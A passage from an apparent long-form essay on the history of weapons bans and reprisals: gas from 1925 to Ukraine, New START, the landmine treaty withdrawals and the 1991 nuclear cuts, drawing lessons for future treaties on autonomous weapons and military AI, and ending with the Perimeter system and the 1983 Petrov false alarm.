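The next rule came out of a League of Nations conference on the arms trade. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2026) describes how the United States proposed a ban on exporting poison gas. Countries without a chemical industry objected that they could not retaliate against an enemy able to make its own. The delegates concluded that a trade ban would achieve little unless states also gave up using gas. On 17 June 1925 they signed a separate protocol that prohibited the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but did not restrict making or storing them.

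The parties to the 1925 Geneva Protocol agreed "to be bound as between themselves", which Zanders reads as a contract that ends when one side breaks it. Many governments spelled this out in reservations, which usually had two clauses. One limited the promise to states that had joined the Protocol, and the other cancelled it towards any enemy that broke the Protocol or whose allies did. Britain, France and the Soviet Union all made such reservations.

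Under the clause on allies, if Italy had gassed British troops in 1940, Britain could have considered itself free to use gas against Germany as well. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, pointed out in a study from the early 1970s that this gave allies a reason to restrain one another, but would also spread a gas war faster once one began.

A reservation also allowed much more than a reprisal does, because a state that relied on it could use gas without limit for the rest of the war. The equivalent in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is the grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until the other player defects once and then defecting forever. Its punishment is harsher than tit-for-tat's, but it works worse when players make mistakes. If two players using it each defect by mistake on one move in a hundred, their cooperation lasts about fifty moves on average and never resumes.

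SIPRI's lawyers thought that custom had overtaken these reservations. In their view all states had come to owe a duty not to use gas, so that a victim could claim only a proportionate reprisal. Even that left a problem, because states disagreed about whether the ban covered tear gas. Suppose that state A thinks tear gas is lawful, state B thinks it is banned, and A uses it:

1. B sees a breach and answers, in proportion as it believes, with a lethal gas.
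2. A believes it has done nothing wrong, so it sees B's reply as the first use of a banned weapon and takes a reprisal of its own.
3. B regards A's reprisal as an unlawful answer to a lawful reprisal, and retaliates again.

Both sides can end up using the worst gases this way without either breaking the law as it understands it. SIPRI doubted that such an orderly sequence would ever occur, but the step from French tear gas to German chlorine in 1915 came close to it, with each side calling the other the first offender. A treaty that let states answer one autonomous weapon with another would carry the same risk if its parties disagreed about which weapons counted as autonomous.

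In the League of Nations disarmament talks of the 1930s, many states opposed using gas even in reply to gas. Those that wanted to keep the right to reply in kind spoke of collective measures, taken only after an impartial investigation had established who used gas first. The victim would then not have judged its own case, but the draft convention never took effect.

### Italy's argument in Ethiopia

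Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. On 22 December, after an Ethiopian counter-attack had cut some Italian supply lines, Italian aircraft began dropping mustard gas bombs in the Takkaze valley. They later sprayed the gas from tanks mounted under the aircraft. Many Ethiopian soldiers fought barefoot or in sandals and light clothing, which exposed their skin. Grip and Hart cite a Soviet estimate that gas caused 15,000 of the 50,000 Ethiopian casualties, but doubt that anyone will ever establish accurate figures.

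Both countries were parties to the Protocol, and neither appears to have made a reservation. Italy first relied on the general law of reprisals. It accused Ethiopian troops of torturing and beheading prisoners, killing non-combatants and using expanding bullets, and pointed out that nothing in the Protocol excluded the ordinary right to respond to such crimes. Some of the accusations were true, and both armies committed atrocities.

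The League committee that handled the war replied that this could not justify the use of gas. SIPRI drew from the episode the general rule that gas may be used only in response to gas, if at all. It cited the reservations as support, since a government would hardly have reserved a right to answer gas with gas if the law already let it use gas against any war crime. SIPRI admitted that this was not conclusive, because governments sometimes reserve rights out of caution. The rule is stricter than the ordinary law of reprisals, under which the response may differ in kind from the breach. The drafters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could adopt it in a single sentence.

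The reprisal argument was also factually false. *Force versus law* (1998), a history of the Red Cross in the war, calls it "a pure lie". Mussolini had authorised gas on 27 October to overcome resistance and on 16 December for "supreme reasons of defence". He did not mention the enemy's methods of war until 28 December, six days after the first gas attack.

Ethiopia had neither gas nor the aircraft to deliver it, so it could not deter Italy by threatening to respond in kind. It asked for an impartial inquiry, but *Proteste inascoltate* (Carnevale, 2023) shows that the great powers opposed one. Britain and France saw Italy as a possible ally against Germany. The Red Cross kept silent despite reports from its own delegates. In 1996, Italy officially admitted that it had used gas.

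### Why the main enemies held back after 1939

When the Second World War began, Britain and Germany promised each other not to use gas first, and both prepared to use it. Between the wars, governments had singled out submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians, and gas for condemnation, but only the restraint on gas lasted.

Mutual restraint in the use of gas survived several incidents during the Second World War. In September 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło used mustard gas and killed several Germans, and the German army assumed, correctly, that the Polish high command had not ordered it. In 1941 German units reported five Soviet gas attacks. Twelve soldiers had mustard burns, but their commanders decided that the evidence was insufficient. In December 1943 a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard bombs. About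 1,000 civilians died along with soldiers, many of them from the gas, and the Allies tried to hide what had happened. At Anzio a German shell set off an Allied store of gas, which drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German commander believed him.

A government that wanted an excuse to start a gas war could have found one in any of these incidents. On paper the great powers had something close to a grim trigger, but in practice they forgave such incidents.

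The simplest explanation for the restraint is fear of retaliation. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's book on Allied policy, stresses that the Allies would have answered enemy use of gas with their own. The pattern of victims fits this explanation. Italy gassed Ethiopians and Japan gassed Chinese, neither of whom could reply in kind, while Germany did not gas the British and Americans, who could. In 1942 Churchill promised Stalin that Britain would use gas on Germany if Germany used it on the Soviet Union. The promise alarmed the British chiefs of staff, who could not check a Soviet claim that Germany had used gas.

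Fear of retaliation alone does not fully explain why governments refrained from using gas, because both sides also feared the bombing of their cities and bombed anyway. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, ask why fear of gas should have restrained governments more than fear of firebombs. They also list wars in which one side could have used gas without much fear of retaliation, including Korea, Algeria and the American campaign against Japanese troops in the caves of the Pacific islands. The last example is imperfect because Japan had gas and was using it in China, although by 1945 it could do little to the United States.

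Legro looks instead at what armed forces wanted to do. British officers had disliked gas since the First World War, when it brought civilian chemists into their affairs, and the air force did not want to carry it in place of other bombs. German doctrine relied on fast movement, which gas would have slowed. Both militaries therefore played down incidents that might have led to its use. They treated other weapons differently. In August 1940 twelve German aircraft bombed London by mistake, killing four people. Hitler had forbidden such raids and sent the crews to the infantry, but Churchill responded by bombing Berlin. Britain's air force had believed in strategic bombing for twenty years and was pressing to begin.

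Legro compared seven episodes involving submarines, bombing and gas, and found that military culture correctly predicted in each whether escalation would follow. None of three rival theories was right in more than three. Seven cases coded by the theory's own author are not a strong test, and some of the evidence can be read differently. Britain ignored reports of Japanese gas use in 1942 partly because it feared gas attacks on India. Fear is a harder explanation to accept for 1944, when India was no longer in danger but the chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence. *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (Legro, 2000) gives more weight to practical obstacles. Germany had not yet put many of its latest agents into usable weapons and was running short of raw materials. Fear of Allied retaliation also influenced its armed forces.

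Price and Tannenwald argue that the armies were unprepared largely because gas was disreputable. They think legal and moral opposition between the wars kept armies from adopting gas as a normal weapon, and that without this opposition gas would probably have become as ordinary as high explosive. Nobody can test this counterfactual directly. The best evidence for it is a comparison in one of Legro's footnotes. American troops burned Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flamethrowers, while some of their countrymen thought it illegitimate to gas them. Neither military value nor fear of reprisal explains that distinction very well.

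The explanations are more compatible than the disputes over them suggest. Fear of retaliation best explains who was attacked with gas and who was not. Legro's theory best explains why accidental uses of gas did not lead to escalation, and the taboo helps explain why armies had neglected gas beforehand. Threats probably helped preserve the rule, but the enemies who made them were reluctant to carry them out.

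### "Never under any circumstances"

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention replaced the promise between enemies with one that each state makes separately. Under Article I, a party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to use chemical weapons, and also never to develop, produce, stockpile or transfer them. The phrase closes the door that Italy tried to use, since an enemy's war crime is a circumstance, and so is an enemy's use of gas. Casey-Maslen concludes in the Lieber Institute series that gas can never be a lawful reprisal, at the very least for the Convention's 193 parties. Most states have withdrawn their reservations to the 1925 Protocol to avoid contradicting the new promise. (The landmine treaty contains the same words.)

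The Convention also deals with the ambiguity that SIPRI worried about. It allows police to use tear gas but forbids it as a method of warfare, so a state can no longer claim that tear gas on the battlefield falls outside the ban.

The promise is credible because the parties also had to give up their stocks. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Convention, inspects factories and has watched its members destroy the stocks they declared. The United States destroyed the last of these in 2023. A state without gas cannot retaliate with it, and has less reason to want to if its neighbours have none either.

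### Three breaches and what answered them

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s and against its own Kurdish population. ACOUP's *Collections* (2020), from a military historian's blog, calls this the biggest burst of chemical warfare since the First World War. The 1925 Protocol was the only ban in force. In July 1988 Iraq's foreign minister admitted using gas but said that Iran had started it, much as German officials had said of France. UN experts confirmed Iraq's attacks, and in 1987 the UN gave its Secretary-General a standing procedure for investigating such allegations. Neither these steps nor the Security Council's condemnation of the use of gas stopped Iraq during the war. A conference in Paris in January 1989 reaffirmed the Protocol.

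Iran told the other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998 that it had begun developing chemical weapons during its war with Iraq, as a deterrent, and had given them up after the ceasefire. Iraq and the United States accused Iran of using them, but UN investigators never established that it had. If Iran didn't use them, the taboo may have been part of the reason, but Iran was also far behind Iraq in chemical weapons and had more to lose from an exchange.

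The second breach was in Syria, which had not joined the Convention when sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus in August 2013. The United States threatened air strikes. Within weeks Syria agreed to join, and it then handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Price, writing on the blog Duck of Minerva (2013), observed that gas had moved countries to meaningful action when 100,000 deaths from other weapons had not. He conceded that the taboo on gas also makes bombs and shells look normal.

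But Syria had not given up all its chemical weapons. International investigators blamed its air force for later attacks with chlorine and sarin. The United States fired cruise missiles at a Syrian air base in 2017, and struck again with Britain and France in 2018. In 2021 the Convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights. The rebels whom the government had gassed had no comparable weapons, and outside states retaliated instead, with conventional missiles. Those strikes were not belligerent reprisals, and many lawyers thought they broke the UN Charter.

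The evidence from Ukraine is strongest for tear gas. In November 2024 the OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories had separately found the tear gas CS in a grenade and a soil sample from a Ukrainian trench. It confirmed CS in further samples in February and June 2025. The OPCW's visits were meant to identify chemicals, and its experts did not name who had used them. Ukraine counts more than 12,500 incidents involving Russian munitions with hazardous chemicals, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine accuses Russia of systematic chemical weapons use at OPCW session*. In November 2026 Ukraine published a 79-page report blaming Russian troops for one tear-gas attack in 2024. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the OPCW found Ukraine's handling of the evidence met OPCW standards. Russia's envoy said the report relied on a fabricated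 post from a defunct Telegram channel.

The graver accusation concerns chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using it and imposed sanctions. The OPCW said at the time that the charges Russia and Ukraine had made against each other were "insufficiently substantiated", according to the Kyiv Independent. Russia denies the accusation, and in July 2026 its envoy accused Ukrainian forces of using chloropicrin munitions in January and April, according to *Russia Awaits the OPCW's Reaction* (Aleshin, 2026), a Russian state media report. In November, Fenin (2026) wrote in the newspaper *Izvestia* that Moscow hoped OPCW experts would visit in 2027.

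No independent finding shows that Ukraine has replied with gas, though doing so would breach the Convention. The public responses to Russia have been sanctions, laboratory reports and diplomatic pressure. Accusations have multiplied since 2024 despite these measures, but the war has not led to anything like the gas exchanges of 1915 to 1918.

Sofaer's worry about giving up reprisals has some force here. From Ethiopia to Syria, governments have mostly used gas on people who could not reply in kind, and under the Convention no law-abiding victim can. But the old rule, which allowed reprisals, did not protect such victims either. Ethiopia, for example, had a legal right to complain but no gas to retaliate with.

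### What helped, and what AI lacks

Gas is fairly easy to recognise. A laboratory can find CS in a soil sample weeks after an attack, even if proving who fired the grenade takes longer. Autonomy leaves no such trace. The same drone may be able to fly under a pilot's control or choose its own targets, and its wreckage may not show which it was doing when it hit. An intrusion planned by an AI model can look just like one planned by a person. If states promised not to be the first to use autonomous weapons or AI-planned intrusions, a false accusation would be easy to make and hard to disprove.

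The difference in military value is probably more important. Price and Tannenwald are right that soldiers never agreed that gas was useless, and it served Italy well in Ethiopia. But the armies best able to use it in the Second World War preferred other weapons. By contrast, armed forces want autonomous weapons, which can keep working when the enemy jams their radio links, and AI that can find flaws in enemy networks. If Legro is right, an accident with a weapon that its owners are eager to use is more likely to lead to escalation, as the bombing of London did in 1940, than to pass without retaliation, as the gas release at Anzio did.

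Drafters of a military AI treaty might most hope to copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspections, because chemicals once seemed impossible to control too. In 1920 the French delegate René Viviani told the League that nobody could prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture, which would be harder than for guns. Industry needs many of the same substances, and farmers still use chloropicrin to treat soil. The Convention solved this problem with what Zanders calls the General Purpose Criterion, which treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted use. A treaty could likewise define a forbidden AI system by its intended purpose. But the Convention also requires the types and quantities of a chemical to match the permitted purpose, so inspectors can question a factory that holds far more than its products need. Software has no quantity to check,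 because a government can make as many copies as it wants from one hidden copy.

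## Breach and exit in two treaties: New START and the landmine ban

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must comply with it even towards a state that breaks it. Most treaties are less demanding. If one party violates an important term, the others may usually stop performing. A state can also usually leave a treaty after giving notice. The war in Ukraine has strained two arms treaties. In 2023 Russia announced that it had suspended New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. In 2025 Ukraine announced that it had suspended the Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans anti-personnel landmines. Neither treaty has a clause that allows suspension.

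### When one party's breach releases another

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, in force since 1980, sets the general rules. Under Article 60, a state may respond to a material breach by suspending or ending the treaty. A breach is material if a party repudiates the treaty without a valid ground or violates a term essential to its purpose.

After a material breach of a treaty between two states, the injured state may suspend all or part of it. In a treaty with many parties, the others can act together against the offender, and a state particularly harmed by the breach can suspend the treaty towards the offender alone. Another rule suits disarmament. If ten countries give up a weapon and one secretly rebuilds it, the other nine are all less safe, so each may suspend its obligations towards all parties.

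Article 60(5) exempts provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties, and specifically mentions bans on reprisals. Without this exception, one army's murder of prisoners would release the other army from its duty to feed the prisoners it held. The judges in *Kupreškić* cited the exception when they rejected the argument that the other side had committed similar crimes.

Weapons bans fall between the two kinds of treaty, since they reduce arsenals and also protect people. Robert Kolb, an international lawyer at the University of Geneva, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) that the landmine convention is primarily a disarmament treaty, but partly a humanitarian one because it governs use in war. He thinks Article 60(5) would probably prevent a member from suspending the convention over another member's breach. A treaty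 on autonomous weapons would raise the same question, which its drafters could settle in the text because a treaty's own rules on breach take precedence over Article 60.

An injured state can also leave the treaty in force and take a countermeasure, which is a smaller step than suspension and easier to reverse.

Article 62 covers cases where no party has broken the treaty but circumstances have changed. A state may withdraw from the treaty or suspend it if the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the state's remaining obligations. According to Kolb, no international tribunal has found these conditions met since the Vienna Convention came into force.

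### New START: what each side stopped doing

New START, signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Satellites can count missile silos and submarines, but they can't show whether a missile carries one warhead or three. Each side could therefore make up to 18 inspections a year, in which inspectors picked a missile and counted its warheads. The two governments also exchanged figures on their forces every six months, told each other when missiles moved, and shared some flight data from missile tests.

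Both sides halted inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia refused, arguing that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching American bases. In November it called off a meeting of the joint commission that dealt with such disputes. The State Department told Congress in January 2023 that Russia was violating the treaty by blocking inspections and avoiding the commission. The department did not find that Russia had exceeded the warhead limit.

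Putin announced the suspension on 21 February 2023 and blamed American support for Ukraine, whose drones had struck Russian bomber bases. Drozdenko (2026), in *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*, describes the suspension as an attempt to use the treaty as leverage against American aid to Ukraine. Russia promised to stay within the limits until the treaty expired. The treaty allowed Russia to withdraw on three months' notice by citing extraordinary events that threatened its supreme interests. By suspending instead, Russia avoided inspections while the United States remained bound by the limits.

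American officials called the suspension legally invalid and responded in stages. In March 2023 Russia did not supply its six-monthly figures, and the United States withheld its own. In June the United States stopped notifying Russia of missile movements, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and withheld its test data. The State Department called these steps countermeasures, told Russia about them beforehand, and promised to reverse them if Russia complied again. Its approach was close to what the International Law Commission asks of a state taking countermeasures.

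The countermeasures did not work, and Russia never let the inspectors back or resumed the exchanges. The American steps copied the Russian ones almost item by item, so Russia lost only information that it had already decided to do without. Russia cared far more about changing American policy on Ukraine than about learning of American missile movements.

In May 2023 the United States voluntarily published its totals (1,419 warheads on 662 deployed missiles and bombers) and invited Russia to do the same, but Russia declined.

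Supporters of the American approach can fairly say that the alternative was to go on giving Russia data and access and getting none in return. They can also say that the dispute was confined to verification and that both sides mostly respected the limits, but this is harder to assess because the checks had ended. In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes a later American compliance report, which judged that Russia was "probably close" to the limit during much of 2024 and may have exceeded it slightly at times. Inspectors might have settled the matter, but without them the United States could not say whether Russia had broken the treaty's central rule.

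### After the treaty expired

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year, without verification. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but in January 2026 he said of the treaty, "If it expires, it expires" (Nuclear Threat Initiative). The treaty expired on 5 February. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang 2026) reports that the United States never formally answered the offer, although negotiators in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed an informal six-month extension.

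Six days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would keep to the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. This promise not to exceed the limits first has the same weakness as a promise of no first use. Either government might conclude from uncertain intelligence that the other had already exceeded them. Both also have reason to prepare for that possibility. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told senators that if Washington began adding warheads, Russia could outpace it in loading extra warheads onto missiles.

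The United States wants a new treaty that covers China as well as Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. In February, China's disarmament ambassador replied that China would not join such talks at this stage, arguing that the United States and Russia should first cut their much larger arsenals. The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), its director, Daryl Kimball, called this "useful but woefully insufficient" and noted that no negotiations had begun. He proposed that the five established nuclear powers freeze the size of their forces while they talk.

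### Why five neighbours of Russia left the landmine ban

In December 1997, 122 countries signed the landmine convention in Ottawa. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), the drafters took the quoted phrase word for word from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Members may not make reservations. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields.

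Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. The United States, China and Russia never joined, though for years the main holdouts largely avoided using the weapon. Russia then mined Ukraine on an enormous scale. Because Russia was not a member, this did not breach the treaty, whatever other rules it broke.

A member of the landmine ban may leave on six months' notice if it explains its reasons. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice in the summer of 2025. The three Baltic states left that December, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February, reducing membership to 162. Human Rights Watch calls the withdrawals harmful but lawful.

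The security case for leaving the landmine ban is based on the imbalance with Russia. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states said their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" in new weapons, according to Poland's Ministry of National Defence. Finland has a 1,340-kilometre border with Russia. Its armed forces concluded that mines would slow an invader and reduce Finnish casualties, and that conscripts could easily learn to use them, as Radio Canada International's *Finland leaves Ottawa mine ban treaty, citing geopolitical security concerns* reports. Finnish officials said the country would not lay mines in peacetime.

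Opponents doubt the military value of anti-personnel mines, and the director of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines said that mines would not help against Russia. Ukrainian lawyers answer that their army's offensive stalled in minefields. But those minefields also contained anti-tank mines, which the convention does not ban, and Russian guns and drones covered the fields. The stalled offensive therefore shows that defended minefields work, but not how much the anti-personnel mines added. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in the convention.

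Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020. At least 84 percent of them were civilians. Mines often kill people long after the war ends.

The exit clause may have hastened the departures. Under Article 20(3), if a state is at war when its six months' notice ends, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war is over. This stops a member from leaving when it is most tempted to lay mines, but it also means that a government that fears an invasion has to leave beforehand. *Statement by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb* said that Finland faced no immediate military threat but had to strengthen its defences. A country that expected to be able to leave once a war had begun could have waited.

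### Ukraine's "suspension"

Ukraine was already at war, so it could not leave in this way. Parliament passed a suspension law on 15 July 2025 by 299 votes to none, and Ukraine notified the United Nations three days later. The explanatory note said that Ukraine shared the convention's aims and intended to comply again once the threat had passed.

Two lawyers at Ukraine's defence ministry, Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, defend the decision in a personal capacity in the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine’s Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025). They accept that an ordinary war cannot count as a fundamental change of circumstances, because the convention was written for war. Ukraine relies on larger changes. Russia broke the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, which gave Ukraine security assurances when it gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory, and Ukraine says that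 Russian leaders intend to destroy it as a nation. The lawyers add that Ukraine warned the other members in 2016 and 2018 about aggression by a non-member and got no response. They also point out that it reduced its stock of mines from 5.6 million in 2015 to 3.4 million in 2020 while fighting was under way in the east. (By then it should have had none, since its four-year deadline passed in 2010.)

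Stuart Casey-Maslen argues in the Lieber Institute series that the suspension is unlawful. The convention has no suspension clause, and its members promised never to use mines under any circumstances. Ukraine cannot rely on Article 62 either, because it does not cover changes that the parties foresaw, and Article 20(3) shows that the drafters foresaw members being at war. Ukraine also may not use the mines on Russian soldiers as a reprisal. Both countries have accepted the 1996 protocol on mines, but its ban on reprisals against civilians does not restore the right to use mines on soldiers.

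Kolb reaches a similar result less firmly. He reasons that a state that may withdraw may also take the lesser step of suspending, but only on the same conditions, so Ukraine's suspension would not take effect until the war ends. He leaves open the argument from changed circumstances, because Ukraine may have joined on the unspoken assumption that it would never face an invader free to use mines, but the Vienna Convention requires a state to give the other parties a chance to object before it acts on such a claim.

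Casey-Maslen's argument is stronger. Ukraine ratified the convention in 2005, and nothing suggests that the Budapest Memorandum, an agreement about nuclear weapons, was an essential basis for that decision. War has made the obligation much harder to keep, but it has not changed what the convention requires. If that difficulty were enough to release a state, a weapons ban would lapse in the wars for which governments wrote it.

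In December 2025 the members declared that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation". Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia had formally objected to Ukraine's suspension, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. But the members' meeting has no power to judge or punish, and Ukraine has continued its suspension. Mine Action Review, which monitors clearance, calls Ukraine's use, production and stockpiling of mines the most serious violations in the convention's history, but notes that Russia uses mines on a far greater scale.

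Ukraine's complaint has respectable precedent, even if its legal argument fails. Early promises not to use gas often bound states only towards other parties. The landmine campaigners deliberately left out any such condition, and Ukraine in effect asked for one after joining. Morrow found that conduct is worst when only one of two enemies has ratified a rule, which suggests that other states will want the same condition.

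### The nuclear cuts of 1991 and 1992

The largest rapid reduction in nuclear arsenals happened without a treaty. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would bring home and destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use on the battlefield or at sea, from its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same.

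Mikhail Gorbachev replied on 5 October with a promise to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and the warheads of tactical missiles, and to take tactical weapons off ships, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended these promises for Russia in January 1992. The Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates that the two sides withdrew perhaps 17,000 weapons. Koch (2018) adds in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* that the total American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994.

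Susan Koch, who worked on arms control on Bush's National Security Council, stresses that the United States encouraged a Soviet response but did not require one for most of its cuts. In terms of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Bush cooperated without threatening to retaliate if Gorbachev did not reciprocate, so a slow or partial reply could not start a round of retaliation. Officials prepared the plan in three weeks and did not need a verification agreement or a Senate vote.

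Bush could make a generous offer because the United States no longer much wanted the weapons he was giving up. Short-range missiles and shells fired from West Germany would have landed in East Germany, and the two had just become one country. After the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, both governments also feared that thousands of small warheads scattered across a disintegrating Soviet Union might fall into other hands. Gorbachev was also unusually receptive. The National Security Archive (2016) found in declassified records that Bush had taken up proposals Gorbachev made years earlier. Koch reports that Gorbachev's first reaction was cautious but positive when Bush described the plan to him shortly before the speech.

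The episode is therefore weaker evidence for reciprocity than it first appears. Each side had its own reasons for its cuts, and the other side's announcement mainly made those cuts easier to defend at home. The Soviet Union also ceased to exist three months after Bush's speech.

The cuts were made without inspections, and American officials later accused Russia of failing to keep all its promises. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, called Russia's advantage in tactical weapons "an intolerable disadvantage" to the United States and criticised New START for leaving them out. The unverified bargain had removed thousands of these weapons quickly, but disagreement over the rest became an obstacle to the next treaty.

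### An AI agreement with absent powers and hidden breaches

If several major military powers stayed outside a ban on some kinds of autonomous weapon, the ban would probably hold best among states that do not expect to fight those powers. States bordering a non-member would be in Finland's position. An exit clause like Article 20(3) would stop them from leaving during a war, which would encourage them to leave in the tense years before one.

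Drafters could instead release members from the ban towards any non-member that used the weapon first, as the old gas reservations did. Under such a clause, members of the landmine ban would have kept the stocks that they in fact destroyed. Less would be lost with autonomous weapons, because a software change could make many drones autonomous, and members would therefore keep much of the capability under any rule. But the release would depend on showing that the non-member had used the weapon first, and a frightened government would probably accept weak evidence. If drafters include such a clause, they should at least require an outside investigation before any member is released, although autonomy leaves so little trace that the investigators might not reach a clear answer.

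Hidden breaches would also undermine a conditional promise between the major powers, because neither side would know whether the other was still keeping it. When Lavrov promised to respect the New START limits as long as the United States did, both governments could watch each other's silos and submarines from space. The suspected Russian excess in 2024 was small and did little to change the balance between two arsenals of that size. A government that secretly trained an AI model to break into an enemy's networks might show no sign of it from space and could gain a large advantage.

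Under an AI agreement, accident reports, notice of large tests and visits to military units would give each government some information. They would also give an injured state something to withhold in response to a breach, without using the forbidden weapon. The New START dispute stayed at this level for three years while the main limits mostly held, but the two governments were withholding information they needed to check those limits. An AI agreement could name a few duties, such as reporting accidents, that no party may suspend in response to a breach, and allow countermeasures that suspend only the other duties. A government could still ignore this rule, as Russia ignored the lack of a suspension clause, but it could not plausibly call its conduct a lawful response.

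The best model for promises that nobody can check is 1991, when governments gave up weapons they had their own reasons to discard. A commitment to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons might fit that model, since few leaders would want software to make that decision for them. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a report that negotiators from the three countries were discussing limits on AI in nuclear arsenals before the Shenzhen summit. An unverified pledge on autonomous drones is much less promising, because armies are eager to have them and a government that suspected cheating would have little reason to hold back its own.

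## Automated retaliation: Perimeter and AI models in simulated crises

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that automated part of the process for launching a retaliatory nuclear strike. Today, software is more likely to advise leaders on whether to retaliate. To see what that advice might be, researchers have had language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders in simulated crises.

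### Perimeter

Soviet planners feared that an American first strike could kill the country's leaders before they ordered a reply. Perimeter, which Western writers often call Dead Hand, entered service in January 1985 to make the reply certain. In most accounts it worked as follows:

1. Senior commanders switched the system on in a crisis.
2. Sensors registered the light, radiation, pressure and tremors of any nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
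3. The system tested whether it could still reach the leadership.
4. If there had been explosions and nobody answered, it passed launch authority to officers in a protected bunker.
5. Those officers could fire rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles as they flew over the country.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, likewise describe a system that handed the decision to a lower-level official instead of launching by itself. Other descriptions leave out the officers and have the sensors trigger an order the highest authority entered in advance. Former Soviet officials have given conflicting accounts of whether a fully automatic version ever existed. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said Perimeter was still on duty, but outsiders cannot check whether a launch still needs a human.

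Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who receives an uncertain warning of attack can wait if retaliation will follow even after his death. But the Soviet government kept the system secret, so it did little to deter the United States. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American defence analysts, want the United States to build its own "dead hand" system to deter an attack on Washington.

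Schwartz and Horowitz worry more that an aggressor might automate its threats. In their example, Russia invades Estonia and threatens Britain and other NATO members with nuclear attack if they help. Such a threat is normally hard to believe, because carrying it out would bring nuclear retaliation on Russia. Schwartz and Horowitz presented this scenario to members of the British parliament and the public in a survey experiment. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated the launch.

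Answers to a hypothetical question are modest evidence of what a cabinet would do, and a real government would have to convince its enemies that it could not switch the system off. Still, the result is a problem for the idea that more credible retaliation would uphold rules, because the automated threat in this case helped the invader against states lawfully defending an ally.

### The false alarm of September 1983

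On 26 September 1983 Oko, the Soviet satellite warning system, reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty at its command centre, was supposed to pass such a warning up the chain of command at once. He judged it a false alarm and waited for other evidence of an attack, but none came. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the warnings. Petrov later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that he did not trust the new equipment.

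Petrov may deserve less credit for preventing a nuclear war than many people give him, because his superiors would still have had to order a retaliatory strike, and Soviet radars would have shown no missiles. But his superiors would have had only minutes to decide, less than a month after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. In terms of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Oko's error was a false report of defection, and a strict tit-for-tat player would have retaliated.

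A programmer could have written Petrov's reasoning, that a real first strike would involve more than five missiles, into the software, but only by thinking of it beforehand. Perimeter would not have reacted to the alarm even if it had been in service, because it required actual explosions. Waiting for explosions is a better safeguard than relying on one sceptical officer, but it works only for a country whose weapons would survive the first strike.

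### The first games with language models

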